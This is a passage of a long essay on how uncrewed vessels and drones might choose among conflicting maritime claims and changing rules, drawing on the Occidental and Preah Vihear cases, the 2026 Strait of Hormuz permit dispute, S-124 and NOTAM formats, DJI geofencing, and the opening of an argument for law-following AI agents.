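*Occidental of Umm al Qaywayn, Inc. v. a Certain Cargo of Petroleum* (1978), a decision of the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit, concerned oil from the seabed near Abu Musa, a small island in the Persian Gulf claimed by both Iran and the emirate of Sharjah. In 1969, the neighbouring emirate of Umm al Qaywayn gave Occidental, an American company, the right to drill between the emirate's coast and the island. Sharjah gave a similar right to a rival company, Buttes, and then extended the island's territorial sea from 3 to 12 nautical miles, into Occidental's area. Iran also claimed this water because it claimed the island. In November 1971, Iranian troops landed on Abu Musa and Buttes began drilling. When tankers later brought some of the oil to the United States, Occidental sued for it.

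To decide who owned the oil, the court would have had to decide who owned Abu Musa, how wide its territorial sea was, and how to divide the continental shelf. It dismissed the case, holding that the US Constitution leaves such questions to the executive branch. A US court follows the executive if the executive has recognized one state's sovereignty, and must decline to decide if the executive has taken no position. The court also found that it had no "manageable standards" for choosing between the claimants.

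The argument about standards is the weaker of the two. The opinion describes states as bound by no law in their dealings with each other, but the International Court of Justice had already decided several territorial disputes under international law. It could decide them because the states involved had accepted its jurisdiction.

The decision for a vessel is simpler than the court's because it covers only whether to enter, which permits to carry and whom to inform, not who owns the water. But a court can dismiss a case, while a vessel has to either enter or stay out. If its designers don't include a rule for choosing between claims, some default in the map data or the planner will determine what it does.

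In the Occidental case, the court's refusal to decide favoured whoever was in control in practice, because the companies that already had the oil kept it. FindLaw's *Exploration in Disputed Territories* warns oil companies that if they prove that a disputed area contains oil, a rival may then exploit it, and US courts will offer no remedy.

In November 1971, Iran and Sharjah agreed to divide the island of Abu Musa and its oil revenue without either giving up its claim. An operator should look for an arrangement like this before applying any rule for choosing between claimants, since it may let a vessel satisfy both.

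### Following the operator's own state

The software can follow the Fifth Circuit's approach by looking up the official position of the operator's own state, C, and applying the law of whichever claimant C recognizes. If C recognizes A, the survey vessel takes the direct route with A's permit and does not report to B. If C recognizes B, the vessel reports to B and carries no permit.

This approach makes the operator accountable, because C's courts can punish it and, if they work as US courts do, will accept C's government's position on who owns the water. A foreign ministry is also better suited than a software company to decide which claims to accept, and all of C's operators would behave the same way.

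But B's patrol has no reason to respect C's view. If C recognizes A's claim, under this rule the vessel passes B's armed coast guard without making the report it expects. A designer can reduce the danger by separating the vessel's legal position from its response to force. The vessel would follow A's law but obey a direct order from B's patrol if refusing would be dangerous, and log that it did so under protest.

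The rule also gives no answer if C is neutral. *Mapping disputed boundaries* (johnparis, 2018), a volunteer mapper's proposal for OpenStreetMap, offers a way to fill this gap. To draw the world from one country's viewpoint, the software would assign each disputed area to the claimant that the country supports, or to the claimant that controls the area if the country is neutral. For a neutral C, the contested water would go to B. The project's voters rejected the proposal, but its definitions are precise enough for a programmer to use.

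The designer also has to specify which state counts as the operator's own. A vessel may fly one state's flag, belong to a company in another and be controlled from a third. The flag state is the natural choice for navigation, but the other two can still regulate the company and the control room staff.

### Following the state in control

Under this rule, the vessel obeys whichever state has de facto control. johnparis proposes testing for control by asking which state would forcibly stop someone who entered without its consent. If that varies with the circumstances, no state has exclusive control. In the running example, that state is B, so the vessel reports to B's coast guard, ignores A's permit rule and sails the 100 km route.

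Control must also be durable. During fighting along a front, the proposal marks an area as controlled by nobody. It then sets waiting periods before the record can change:

| How the fighting ends | When the new control counts as durable |
|---|---|
| Both sides formally state who has control | At once |
| Ceasefire | After six months, if it holds |
| No agreement, but no sustained fighting | After two years |

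This rule can be applied from observable evidence, without deciding which state holds title. It also protects the vessel from the state most likely to board it. But it rewards force, since any state that can keep its rival's patrols away will gain the obedience of every vessel programmed this way. The waiting periods weaken this objection, because a sudden seizure doesn't change which rules vessels follow for months, but a state that is patient enough will still gain their obedience.

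At sea, the test may also return no answer. Iran went to war with Israel and the United States on 28 February 2026, and now requires ships to get its permission before passing through the Strait of Hormuz, between Iran and Oman. International Business Times' *Strait of Hormuz Still Choked as US Destroys Iranian Mine-Laying Drone* describes the two sides' positions at the start of December. Iran says it controls the strait and that ships crossing without approval are fair targets. The United States says its escorted lanes are open and safe, and it is also blockading Iranian ports. Iran may attack a ship that lacks its permission, and the US Navy may stop one bound for an Iranian port. Who will use force therefore depends on the ship's route and destination, so a program that allows only one controlling state per area would be wrong for some of the traffic.

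### Obeying every claimant

A vessel can also try to comply with both A's and B's laws. Let S_A be the set of actions that A's law allows and S_B the set that B's law allows. The vessel may then choose only from S_A ∩ S_B, the actions that both laws allow. In the running example, it applies for A's permit, reports to B and takes the direct route. If A and B both accept this, the vessel breaks neither law, and the operator does some paperwork but saves 80 km.

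Obeying every claimant requires the least political judgement of the six rules, which makes it attractive to a private company. But it lets any state impose duties simply by making a claim. In May 2026, Iran's new Persian Gulf Strait Authority published the limits of the zone it says it supervises. *Iran Draws New Maritime ‘Oversight Zone’ Across Strait of Hormuz* (Schuler, 2026) reports that the zone runs from a line between Kuh Mobarak in Iran and the south of Fujairah in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) to a line between Qeshm Island and Umm al-Qaiwain. *UAE, 4 Gulf states reject Iran's new authority to manage traffic* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that the UAE, Bahrain, Kuwait, Qatar and Saudi Arabia rejected the announcement, saying that the zone includes the territorial waters of neighbouring states. A ship programmed to obey every claimant would still need Iran's permit to pass through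 the strait, even in waters that the UAE regards as its own.

One reply is to filter the claimants. The OpenStreetMap proposal would count only claims by full members of the UN General Assembly and by entities that control territory and are recognized by at least ten members. This would stop a rebel group or a hoaxer from closing a shipping lane just by announcing a claim. It would not exclude a very broad claim by an established state such as Iran. To exclude that, a designer would have to judge the claim's legal merit, which this rule was supposed to avoid.

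### Weighing the claims

Another approach is to put a number on each claim. Suppose that the vessel carries A's permit, and that B might seize it for treating A as the authority there. The operator estimates a 30% chance of seizure on the direct route and values the loss of time and equipment at the equivalent of 400 km of sailing. The expected cost of the direct route is then:

100 + 0.30 × 400 = 220 km

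The detour scores 180 km, which is less than the direct route's score, so the planner takes the detour. The direct route scores 100 + 400p, where p is the chance of seizure, so the two routes are equal when p = 80/400, or 20%. Below that, the planner chooses the direct route.

Shipping companies and their insurers already use this method, and it always gives an answer, even when the operator's government is neutral and nobody has clear control. It also takes into account how great the danger is, whereas a rule that treats a 1% chance of seizure the same as a 90% chance will waste a lot of fuel.

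But the calculation weighs the risk of punishment rather than whether the route is lawful, and it ignores whether A's or B's claim is valid. If B's patrol boat goes into dock and the chance of seizure drops to 15%, the direct route's risk-adjusted length falls to 160 km and the planner takes it, although neither state has changed its law. If sailing without A's permit would cut the chance of seizure to 10%, that length would fall to 140 km. Since A never patrols, the missing permit would add no penalty, and the planner would recommend breaking A's law because A is the weaker state.

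The probabilities are also hard to estimate. Khaleej Times' *Is Strait of Hormuz open today?* (2026) gives figures from the Joint Maritime Information Center (JMIC), which issues security advice to merchant ships. From 1 to 26 November, 17 tankers were struck in the strait. US naval data showed about 32 assisted crossings a day late in that period. If that rate held throughout, about 2% of crossings ended in a strike. A ship-tracking site counted only 5.4 crossings a day by ships with their tracking signals on, which would put the figure at about 12%. Neither source counts all the traffic. If a voyage were worth making only when the chance of a strike was below 5%, the planner would sail on the 2% estimate and turn back on the 12% one. This method also treats a missile strike as a financial penalty, like a fine.

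A defender of weighing could use the strength of each legal claim instead of the chance of punishment. For example, an operator's lawyers might estimate a 70% chance that an international court would uphold A's claim. This puts the law back into the calculation, but the lawyers would have no agreed method for reaching that figure, which is close to what troubled the Fifth Circuit. The operator also might not know how to act on the figure, because a vessel either reports to B or doesn't. Estimates of the chance of seizure are more useful as a safety limit, where another rule first determines which options are lawful and the operator then discards any that are too dangerous.

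### Staying out

The vessel can treat all contested water as closed and take the 180 km detour. This adds 80 km to the trip, but the vessel needs neither A's permit nor B's approval, and no claimant has grounds to complain.

During a conflict, authorities often advise ships to stay out of the area. JMIC's *Blockade Enforcement* (2026) advises ships that don't need to cross the area around Hormuz to "remain well clear". In July, after several attacks, the IMO urged owners to keep crews out of the strait unless their safety could be assured, according to PortNews' *IMO urges ships to avoid Strait of Hormuz* (2026). An uncrewed vessel has no crew to endanger, but it can still block a channel or leak fuel if it is damaged.

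Not every ship has this option. When the IMO gave its advice, nearly 6,000 seafarers were on ships already in the Persian Gulf, where the only way out by sea is through the Strait of Hormuz. Some territories have no undisputed approach.

Staying out also gives claimants an incentive to exaggerate. A state that draws a larger zone will push these vessels further away without losing anything, and after some years it may point to the empty water as evidence that others accept its claim. A private operator can reasonably answer that defending navigation rights is a job for governments. The answer is less convincing if one manufacturer supplies the software for half the ships in a region, because a single default setting could then empty a shipping lane.

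### Asking a person

The software can also refer the question to the vessel's master. It should do so at P, before the two routes separate, and its message should include A's claim, B's claim, the evidence of B's patrols and the cost of each option. A message that reads only "Enter B's waters?" assumes that B's claim is valid. The software also needs a deadline for the reply and a default if the master misses it. The default can be the detour, which breaks neither state's law.

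The legal case for asking is strong. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* points to agency law, the rules for people who act on behalf of others, under which an agent must sometimes ask the person who gave the instructions to clarify them. The voluntary IMO code also requires the master to approve a new voyage plan.

Asking the master does not settle which rule to follow, though. A tired master with forty vessels to supervise may approve whatever the software lists first. Links also tend to fail near tense borders, where jamming is common. But the master can phone both coast guards, consult a lawyer, or ask C's foreign ministry whether it objects to a report to B, which the planner usually can't do. This takes hours, so the planner has to ask the master before departure.

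### When A forbids what B requires

Suppose A now forbids any vessel in its zone to report to B's coast guard. B's law still requires vessels in the contested water to report, so S_A ∩ S_B no longer contains any way of crossing that water, and a vessel that obeys every claimant cannot cross.

| Choice rule | Before A's ban | After A's ban |
|---|---|---|
| Own state's view, C recognizes A | Direct route with permit, no report | The same |
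| Own state's view, C recognizes B | Direct route with report, no permit | The same, with a second breach of A's law |
| De facto control | Direct route with report, no permit | The same, with a second breach of A's law |
| Every claimant | Direct route with permit and report | Detour |
| Weighing | Detour if the chance of seizure is above 20% | The same sum, plus A's expected penalty for a report |
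| Staying out | Detour | Detour |
| Asking a person | The master chooses | The master chooses between breaking one state's law and taking the detour |

Shipping companies face a similar conflict at Hormuz. Schuler writes that shipowners seeking Iran's authorization had to supply cargo values, crew nationalities, origins and destinations, and previous flags. According to MarineLink's *Iran Blacklists 45 Tankers for Crossing Strait of Hormuz* (2026), Iran's strait authority said ships that broke its rules could face fines, detention and confiscation of their cargo. Hindustan Times' *Iran expands Strait of Hormuz blacklist to tugboats* reports that by late November the authority had blacklisted 266 vessels for crossing without permission.

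The US Treasury's sanctions office (OFAC) warns shipowners in *Sanctions Risks of Iranian Demands for Strait of Hormuz Passage* (2026) that US and non-US persons risk sanctions or penalties for engaging with Iran's strait authority. This includes "responding to information demands" in return for a guarantee of safe passage, even if no money changes hands. A shipowner may lose access to US banks by answering Iran's questions, or lose the ship by refusing.

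This case differs from the running example because the United States does not claim the strait. Its power over the shipowner comes from nationality and from the role of US banks in world trade, so a search for the states that claim a given position would not find the US rule. The system has to look up the laws that apply to the operator as well as those that apply to the place. The US rule also varies by operator. US persons are generally barred from dealing with Iran's government, while foreign companies risk sanctions. A single entry would not suit every operator, because "reporting forbidden" would be too strict for some and "reporting allowed" would be dangerous for all.

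An operator may be able to avoid the conflict by asking for an exemption. OFAC can authorize dealings that would otherwise be unlawful, and A could do the same for reports made only for safety. The software should therefore store each prohibition with the name of the office that can grant exemptions from it.

A's ban also needs a definition of "report". Many ships broadcast their identity, position and course by radio so that others can avoid them, and B's coast guard can receive the broadcast. If it counts as a report, obeying A means switching off the transponder, which is a safety device. At least one tanker has crossed Hormuz with its transponder off, but an uncrewed vessel doing the same could be very hard for other ships to avoid. A lawyer should ask A whether the ban covers the broadcast. Until A answers, the cautious course is to leave the transponder on and stay out of the zone.

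### Silence that counts as consent

A state might pass such a law because its behaviour can affect its legal title to territory. Under the doctrine of acquiescence, a court can treat a state's silence as consent when the circumstances called for an objection. A leading example is the International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning the Temple of Preah Vihear* (1962), in which Cambodia and Thailand both claimed an ancient temple in the mountains between them.

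A 1904 treaty between Siam (now Thailand) and France, which then ruled Cambodia, placed the border along the watershed and left a joint commission to fix the exact line. Siam lacked the means to make the maps, so it asked French officers to do it. Their map, completed in 1907, put the temple in Cambodia. The commission never approved the map, and the court found that it was not binding when it was made. Thailand argued that the true watershed left the temple in Thailand.

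What decided the case was how Siam behaved afterwards. In its full judgment, the International Court of Justice (1962) lists the occasions on which Siam could have objected:

- **1908:** Siam received fifty sets of the maps. Its interior minister, Prince Damrong, thanked the French envoy and asked for fifteen more copies for provincial governors.
- **1930:** The prince visited the temple, where a French official received him with the French flag flying. Siam did not protest.
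- **1937:** Siam's survey department produced a map showing the temple in Cambodia, although the country's own survey had by then found that the line departed from the watershed.
- **1947:** Thailand complained to a conciliation commission about other parts of the border but did not mention the temple.

The court held by nine votes to three that the temple was in Cambodian territory. The circumstances had "called for some reaction, within a reasonable period", and Siam had not objected to the map. Even if Siam's acceptance of the map in 1908 was doubtful, Thailand could no longer deny it, because Thailand had enjoyed a stable border for fifty years while France and Cambodia relied on the map. Thailand argued that it had no need to protest because its own officials were looking after the temple, but the court found that acts by local officials could not outweigh the consistent attitude of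 the central government.

Developers who work for governments should read the part about the 1937 map. The court counted it as evidence of what Thailand believed, even though it may have been meant only for internal military use. Thailand also explained that it had used a map that showed the temple in Cambodia because no other was as convenient. The court was not persuaded, since Thailand could have added a reservation. A navy that loads B's boundary file into its drones because no better file is available might have to give the same explanation. The file should therefore carry a note that the navy uses it only for navigation and does not accept B's claim.

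### Government craft and private craft

If a private survey vessel reports to B, that does not mean C has recognized B's claim. Acquiescence concerns the conduct of states, and a company cannot normally give away a government's rights. In a 2002 case between Indonesia and Malaysia over two islands, the International Court of Justice gave no weight to private fishing that had no basis in official regulations. It did count the rules that the colonial authorities in Borneo had made for collecting turtle eggs on the islands.

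The same reasoning could help B. The vessel's report is a private act, but B's reporting law and the coast guard's enforcement of it are acts of a state. Thousands of logged reports would help B show that it has governed the water for years. A can limit the damage by protesting, and its failure to protest would matter much more than anything the vessel does.

The IMO's governing council agreed in July 2026 that countries should reject Iran's efforts to impose sovereignty over the Strait of Hormuz, according to gCaptain's *Countries Must Reject Iran Efforts to Control Hormuz, UN Agency Document Says* (2026). Shipping associations argue in a letter, reproduced in MarineLink's *Shipping Companies Release Joint Letter Regarding Strait of Hormuz Fees*, that compulsory charges there would set a precedent and make similar charges harder to resist elsewhere. The associations can't forfeit a state's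 rights by paying, but their members would have to operate under the practice that followed.

Some governments also protest another state's maritime claim by deliberately doing what it forbids. The United States has used ships and aircraft this way since 1979, in what it calls freedom-of-navigation operations. The destroyer that crossed India's EEZ in 2021 without asking for consent was on one of these operations. Because the ship's conduct was the protest, asking for consent would have undermined the American position that none was needed.

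Critics say that such operations risk a clash, and that a written protest is enough to prevent acquiescence. The Preah Vihear judgment partly supports them, because a diplomatic note in 1908 might have saved Thailand's case. Supporters reply that a right nobody uses becomes harder to defend, however many written protests a government sends. The US escorts at Hormuz partly resemble these operations, but their main purpose is to move cargo safely during a war, and the ships crossing are private. The US military says more than 4,000 commercial vessels have crossed under its protection, according to International Business Times.

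A navy that wants to use uncrewed craft in this way should program them to follow its own government's view of the claims, and officials should approve each voyage. If the craft obeys every claimant, it will request permission that its government says it does not need. If it stays out of contested water, it cannot carry out the operation. Even when it follows its government's view, the coastal state may deny that it is a ship and describe it as stray equipment rather than a vessel exercising a right.

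### A combined rule for the survey vessel

A designer does not have to pick only one of the six. For a private vessel that is in no hurry, a reasonable order would be:

1. Look for an interim arrangement between A and B, and follow it if it covers the voyage.
2. Remove any option that the laws binding the operator forbid, wherever the vessel is. A report that breaches sanctions would go at this step.
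3. If a remaining option satisfies both A and B, and the risk of seizure is acceptable, take it. State in the permit application and in the report that neither one accepts a claim to the water.
4. Otherwise, take the detour.
5. If the detour is closed, ask the master and wait at P for an answer.

Before A's ban, the vessel would sail the 100 km route with A's permit and report to B if the chance of seizure was low. After the ban, it would take the 180 km detour, and if a storm closed the detour, it would stay in harbour until the master replied. The statement in step 3 may not satisfy either coast guard, and a patrol that objects to A's permit will probably object to the disclaimer too. But the statement has no drawback, and it makes the vessel's log less useful to whichever state later wants to cite it.

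A government vessel from A should not use this list. At step 3, before the ban, it would report to B's coast guard from water that A claims, and B could use the recording as evidence for its own claim.

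## Rules that change during a mission

At 10 km/h, the survey vessel needs ten hours to cover the direct route from P to Q. It leaves with a rule base, a permit from A and a choice between the two claimants, and any of these can go out of date before it arrives. A may suspend its permits while the vessel is in the contested water, or B may close the area for a naval exercise.

### What an update must carry

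An update needs an area, a rule, an issuer and the time the rule takes effect. The vessel must add the time it received the message, because the issuer can't know that. The example below shows why the log needs both times.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:30 | A issues a notice that suspends all survey permits from 12:00 |
| 12:00 | The suspension takes effect while the vessel is surveying with its link down |
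| 12:40 | The link returns and the vessel receives the notice |
| 12:45 | The vessel switches off its survey instruments |

The vessel surveyed without a valid permit for 45 minutes, but its system had no way to detect this for the first 40. If the log records only when A's rule took effect, the vessel appears to have continued despite notice for all 45 minutes. If it records only when the vessel received the rule, the rule appears to begin at 12:40, and the log does not show that the previous 40 minutes of surveying were unlicensed. With both times, an investigator can separate the 40 minutes before notice from the 5 minutes after it. A's courts may still impose a penalty for all 45 minutes, since some offences do not depend on what the offender knew.

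Database designers call a record bitemporal if it stores both when a rule applies and when the vessel received it. The begin and end dates in S-121 cover only the period in which a rule applies, so the operator has to add the time of receipt. Because the operator has a motive to record a later time than the actual one, a delivery receipt signed by the satellite provider would be better evidence than the vessel's own log. The log should also show whether the link failed or someone switched it off.

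The time of issue matters too. If A issued its notice at 12:30, effective from 12:00, no vessel could have complied for the first half hour, however good its link.

### Warnings at sea

Ships receive urgent safety information as navigational warnings. The world's seas are divided into 21 areas called NAVAREAs, and a coordinator in each one broadcasts warnings by satellite. The warnings have traditionally been text messages for a crew to read. S-124 is the International Hydrographic Organization's format for sending them as data that a chart display can draw and a program can search.

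IHO (2025) announced the adoption of edition 2.0.0, the format's first operational edition. According to Marine Technology News, from January 2026 ships may use chart displays built for the S-100 family of standards, and all new systems must comply after the transition period ends on 1 January 2029. Older displays will probably remain in use for years after that.

The IHO's *S-124 Navigational Warnings* (edition 1.0.0, 2023) puts one warning in each data set. A mandatory preamble identifies the warning and the agency that produced it. Other parts can describe the problem and its location, and an optional area shows where its effects reach. If a lighthouse fails, for example, the location is the lighthouse, and the affected area is the water from which ships would normally see it. All times are in UTC.

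A warning stays valid until its cancellation date or until a later message cancels it. In an example from IHO's *S-124 Data Capture and Encoding Guide* (2023), a warning about broken fog signals has a publication date but no cancellation date. Software that requires every rule to have an end date would mishandle this warning.

A vessel that was out of range may have missed a cancellation, so coordinators can regularly issue an in-force bulletin, which lists every active warning in a series. The vessel compares the list with its stored warnings, and if the list includes a number it does not hold, it has missed a message. If there are no active warnings, the bulletin includes an explicit code for that, so the software can distinguish an absence of warnings from a failed receiver.

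S-124 is less suitable for changes in the law. Its categories describe hazards to navigation. A producer can add its own category, but A's suspension of permits would still be described largely in free text. The vessel's system would detect that something had changed in a certain area, but the master might have to work out what. The specification also allows data sets to overlap, so two authorities can issue valid files for the same water.

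### Notices for aircraft and drones

Aviation authorities publish temporary changes as notices to airmen, or NOTAMs. A NOTAM has separate fields for the location, the start and end times, and often the lower and upper height limits. It can be new, or it can replace or cancel an earlier one. The rule is usually in a free-text field full of abbreviations, so a program can extract where and when the rule applies more easily than what it forbids.

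The European Union's drone zones come closer to what a machine needs. Under a 2019 regulation, member states that define special zones for drones must publish them in a common digital format. A record can give the zone's outline, height limits, times, the authority to contact, and a code for the type of restriction, such as a ban or a need for authorization. Drones in several standard classes must be able to load this data and warn the remote pilot of a possible breach, but the regulation does not require them to stop themselves.

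### Blocking the vehicle or warning the operator

For about a decade, software from DJI, a Chinese company and the largest maker of consumer drones, stopped its drones from taking off in restricted zones, such as those around major airports. The company began removing these blocks in Europe in 2024 and ended them in the United States in January 2025. Its app now shows the aviation regulator's zones and warns pilots, but they can fly anyway.

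DJI argued that the law makes the operator responsible for the flight, and that drones now broadcast an ID that helps the authorities find offenders. It also said that blocking flights had delayed people with permission to fly, including emergency services that had to ask the company to unlock their drones. Brendan Schulman, a former head of policy at DJI, warned that the change could greatly affect safety, especially among pilots who know little about airspace restrictions. Four days before the announcement, a drone had hit a firefighting aircraft over Los Angeles, where the authorities had temporarily banned drone flights.

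Blocking is most useful when the map is current and the pilot is careless. It does harm when the map is out of date or the manufacturer's database lacks the pilot's permit. Neither blocking nor warning works for a temporary ban until the drone receives the new zone.

DJI's argument is weaker for an uncrewed vessel, because nobody is on board to read a warning. If the link is down, only a rule enforced on board can stop the survey. But a manufacturer that blocks every vessel from A's zone also enforces A's claim in water that B claims. The operator should therefore use the choice rule to decide which rules the vessel enforces itself, and have the software send warnings about the rest. The master should be able to override a block, and the log should record the override and the reason.

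### Rival notices in the Strait of Hormuz

In June 2026, ships in the Strait of Hormuz received conflicting instructions about which route to take. Republic World's *Now, A ‘Transit Permit’ Mandatory To Cross Strait Of Hormuz* reports that Iran had begun requiring transit permits in May and that its new strait authority sent the rules to shipping companies electronically. Five Gulf states rejected both the authority and its route on 22 May. Khaleej Times reports that the IMO's safety committee, then in session, adopted a resolution encouraging ships to keep using the route that the IMO recognizes.

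PortNews' *Iran forces ships to seek permits and insurance for Hormuz transits* describes the Iranian terms in force in June, which were precise enough to encode. The authority normally reviewed an application within 48 hours. A permit covered one passage and expired within five days of issue. Ships had to use a corridor near Larak Island, and any other route was a violation. But on 20 June, the Joint Maritime Information Center's *Strait of Hormuz Open* (2026) advised ships that they could use a southern route, by day or night, without coordinating with anyone.

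Three days later, the Oman National Hydrographic Office asked the coordinator of NAVAREA IX to broadcast a warning about a temporary corridor that Oman had prepared with the IMO. The usual lanes were unsafe, so the notice gave departing ships one route north of them and one south. The southern route lay within Omani waters, according to The Maritime Executive's *IRGC Navy Rejects Oman's Safe-Passage Plan for Strait of Hormuz* (2026).

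The navy of Iran's Revolutionary Guards (IRGC) rejected the plan within about a day. It insisted that ships use only routes announced by Iran and coordinate with its forces, as The National's *IRGC says ships must use Iran-approved routes through Strait of Hormuz* (2026) reports. On 25 June, the IMO paused the evacuation after an attack on a ship that had crossed outside the plan.

| | Iran's strait authority | Oman, with the IMO |
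|---|---|---|
| Route | Corridor near Larak Island | Two temporary routes, north and south of the usual lanes |
| Rule | Permit required; other routes prohibited | An option for ships leaving the Gulf |
| Channel | Electronic messages and the authority's own channels | Warning broadcast through NAVAREA IX |
| Duration | Up to five days per permit | Temporary; the IMO paused its plan after two days |

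Ships did not all follow the same notice. The Maritime Executive's *Tension Between Iran and Oman as IMO Gulf Exit Plan Mobilizes* describes tracking data from midday on 25 June, when some tankers were leaving by the Omani channel while others were entering through it, against Oman's instructions. Others appeared in the usual lanes, though some of those positions may have been false. Traffic on Iran's northern route was also increasing.

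The dispute continued after the June truce collapsed. In August, Iran's authority asked cargo owners to check its blacklist before chartering a ship, according to Xinhua's *Iran says violating vessels to face restrictions on future passages* (2026). A parliamentary committee also approved part of a draft plan to charge for services in the strait. A database should mark such a draft as proposed, or the vessel may treat it as law. In November, the authority blacklisted 26 tugboats for serving ships in what it calls the illegal southern corridor, according to ABNA24's *Iran’s Strait of Hormuz authority blacklists 26 tugboats over transit violations* (2026).

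### Whose signature counts

IALA's *Web Service Based S-100 Data Exchange* (2024), a guideline for marine data services, describes a package for S-100 data sets that can carry signature metadata, so a vessel could check who issued a notice. But if Iran and Oman both signed their files correctly, the vessel would still have to know which of them had authority over the route.

Iran relies on the memorandum it signed with the United States in June. Shafaq News' *Iran insists prior clearance for Hormuz transit* describes Article 5 of the memorandum as giving Iran responsibility for coordinating navigation. The United States and several Gulf states regard the strait as an international waterway, even though it lies within Iranian and Omani territorial waters. Under the law of the sea convention, states beside a strait should refer new sea lanes to the IMO, and should cooperate if the lanes cross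 the waters of more than one of them. Iran has signed the convention but not ratified it.

On this basis, Oman has the better case for the southern route, since it runs through Omani waters and Oman worked with the IMO. Oman's authority over the northern route is weaker wherever that route enters Iranian waters. Iran's part in the plan is unclear, because the IMO said it had negotiated the corridor with Iran and others, while the IRGC's navy complained that nobody had coordinated the new route with Iran. A list of trusted issuers should therefore name the office and its subject, because "Iran" may refer to two offices that disagree.

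The operator can prepare this list before departure, using the choice rule to decide which issuer's notices the vessel follows in each area. When two notices arrive, the software should first check whether they conflict. Oman's notice was an offer and Iran's was an order, so a ship using Iran's corridor with an Iranian permit would not have broken Oman's notice. BIMCO (2026), a shipping association, pointed out that the IMO plan did not change the master's overriding authority over safety. If the notices conflict and the list doesn't settle which one to follow, the software should keep the vessel outside the area and refer the decision to the master.

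A notice from an office that isn't on the list can still be evidence of danger. The Maritime Executive considered the IRGC navy's safety warning a credible threat because Iranian forces had recently attacked ships. The planner should raise its risk estimate for the southern route even if the operator thinks the order has no legal force.

Cancellations need the same care. The IMO announced its pause in a public statement, but Oman's corridor had reached ships as a navigational warning. A vessel that read only navigational warnings would have kept treating the plan as active unless a cancellation also went out through that channel.

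### Fitting a new rule among the old ones

Once the vessel accepts an update, the reasoning engine must determine which earlier rules the update overrides. Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2026) developed a method for this in *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms*, using a software agent that answers questions about people's preferences. A user might forbid the agent to share her medical records and later allow it to tell her husband about her prescriptions.

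The agent gives each instruction a time stamp and, in the version they tested, treats anything that nobody has permitted as forbidden. Applied to A's survey law, its rules for resolving conflicts would work like this:

| A's instructions | Result |
|---|---|
| A ban on all surveying, then permission to measure depth | The vessel may measure depth |
| Permission to measure depth, then a ban on all surveying | The vessel may not measure depth |
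| Permission for all surveying and a ban on sonar, in either order | The vessel may survey without sonar |
| Permission to survey and a ban on disturbing whales, in either order | The vessel may survey where this disturbs no whales |

The outcome depends on timing only in the first two rows. In the other two, the ban covers only part of what A permitted, so it removes only that part.

Olson and colleagues tested the agent on 1,536 artificial dialogues covering every type of conflict, and it answered all of them correctly. This is good evidence that the software follows its own rules, but the test covered only one kind of action, sharing preferences, and one person's instructions at a time. Olson and colleagues note that the method cannot weigh the norms of several people, so it could not settle a conflict between A and B.

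The second row is also legally doubtful. In many legal systems, a later general law leaves an earlier specific one in force. If A already allowed emergency depth measurements, a new ban on surveying might not end that exception, but this method would delete it.

Two other features of the method would cause problems at sea. The agent timestamps an instruction when it encodes it. This makes no difference in a conversation, but if a delay caused a vessel to receive Monday's permission after Tuesday's ban, the agent would treat the permission as newer. A vessel should order rules from the same issuer by time of issue. The method also uses norms only to block or allow plans the agent already has, so B's duty to report would allow the vessel to send a report but would not prompt it to do so.

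### A rule change while the robot is moving

A new rule can also turn a lawful position into a breach. Waldner and colleagues tested this with their simulated robot arm. At the third step of each run, they forced the sign back to white and added a rule that the cube must return to its starting cell.

In 152 of 400 runs (38%), the cube was in the centre cell when the new rule took effect. In 112 of these, a green sign had permitted the cube to be there until the change withdrew that permission. In the other 40, the cube was already in breach or entered at that moment. Under the repair duty to leave the centre, the cube reached a legal cell by the next step in 114 of the 152 cases (75%). The cube returned to its starting cell in 329 of all 400 runs (82%).

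The trial shows that a planner can adopt a new rule without restarting and act on a repair duty. It does not test late or disputed updates, because the rule arrived instantly and came from the only lawmaker.

The 112 cases also raise a question of fairness, because no planner could have avoided those breaches without declining to use a permission it had. The survey vessel would have the same problem on a larger scale. If A ordered it out with immediate effect when it was 15 km into the contested water, it would need an hour and a half to leave. A fair order would allow that time. If the order doesn't, the log should record that the change of law created the breach, and how quickly the vessel responded.

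### Continue, leave, hold or return

A vessel that receives a rule change, or loses its link and can't receive one, has four basic options. Suppose it is 15 km into the 40 km stretch, and the nearest edge of the contested water is 6 km to the north, where a third state's territorial sea begins.

| Response | Advantage | How it can be unlawful |
|---|---|---|
| Continue to Q | Follows the route that the master approved | Spends another 25 km in water that A may have closed |
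| Leave by the shortest way | Ends the breach of A's order after 6 km | Enters the third state's waters, possibly without a required permit |
| Hold position | Gives the master time to reply | Prolongs a breach; in a territorial sea, passage must normally be continuous |
| Return to P | Uses water that the vessel has already crossed | Crosses 15 km of A's zone again, perhaps without permission |

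Turning back may not be the safest choice, even on a known route, because a permit may cover only one crossing. Under Iran's June terms, a ship that turned back might have needed a new permit. Many drones fly home automatically when they lose their link, but their path may cross a temporary zone created since take-off. EU rules require drones in several classes to recover the link or end the flight predictably, in a way that reduces the effect on other people. Landing immediately may meet this requirement better than flying home.

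When the IMO announced its Hormuz plan, its *Operational FAQs* (2026) told ships to stay where they were and wait. A five-day Iranian permit could have expired while a ship followed that advice.

In every case, the survey vessel should first switch off its survey instruments, which may be enough to comply with A's permit law. If A has closed the water to all vessels, the vessel should leave by the shortest route that does not break the rules elsewhere, which here means going back 15 km. If only the link has failed, it has a better reason to continue slowly along the approved route. The master should approve a response for each leg before departure, because it may be impossible to reach anyone when the vessel needs one.

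The vessel should also treat old permissions and old bans differently while the link is down. For example, after six hours without receiving an in-force bulletin, it could keep obeying every stored ban but stop relying on A's permit, which A may have withdrawn. If nothing has changed, the vessel loses some survey time. When the link returns, it should download the current bulletin and check the permit with A before switching the instruments back on.

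## When obeying the law means failing the task

If A withdraws its permit when the survey vessel is halfway through its work, the planner can find a lawful route home but no lawful way to finish the survey. A designer can either bar the planner from choosing unlawful plans or have it penalize them heavily, but someone must first decide whether an operator may have a machine that will break the law for it at all.

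### The case for agents that refuse

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, argue that an AI agent should be loyal to its principal, the person or organization it works for, only within the law. The agent should refuse an illegal order, and it should also refuse to use illegal means to carry out a lawful one. Their argument has six steps:

1. Agents will be able to break the law. A system that can do whatever a person can do at a computer can also commit extortion or launder money.
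2. Obedience does not prevent this. Developers cannot yet guarantee that an agent will do what its principal intends, and a perfectly obedient agent would still break the law for a principal who wanted it to.
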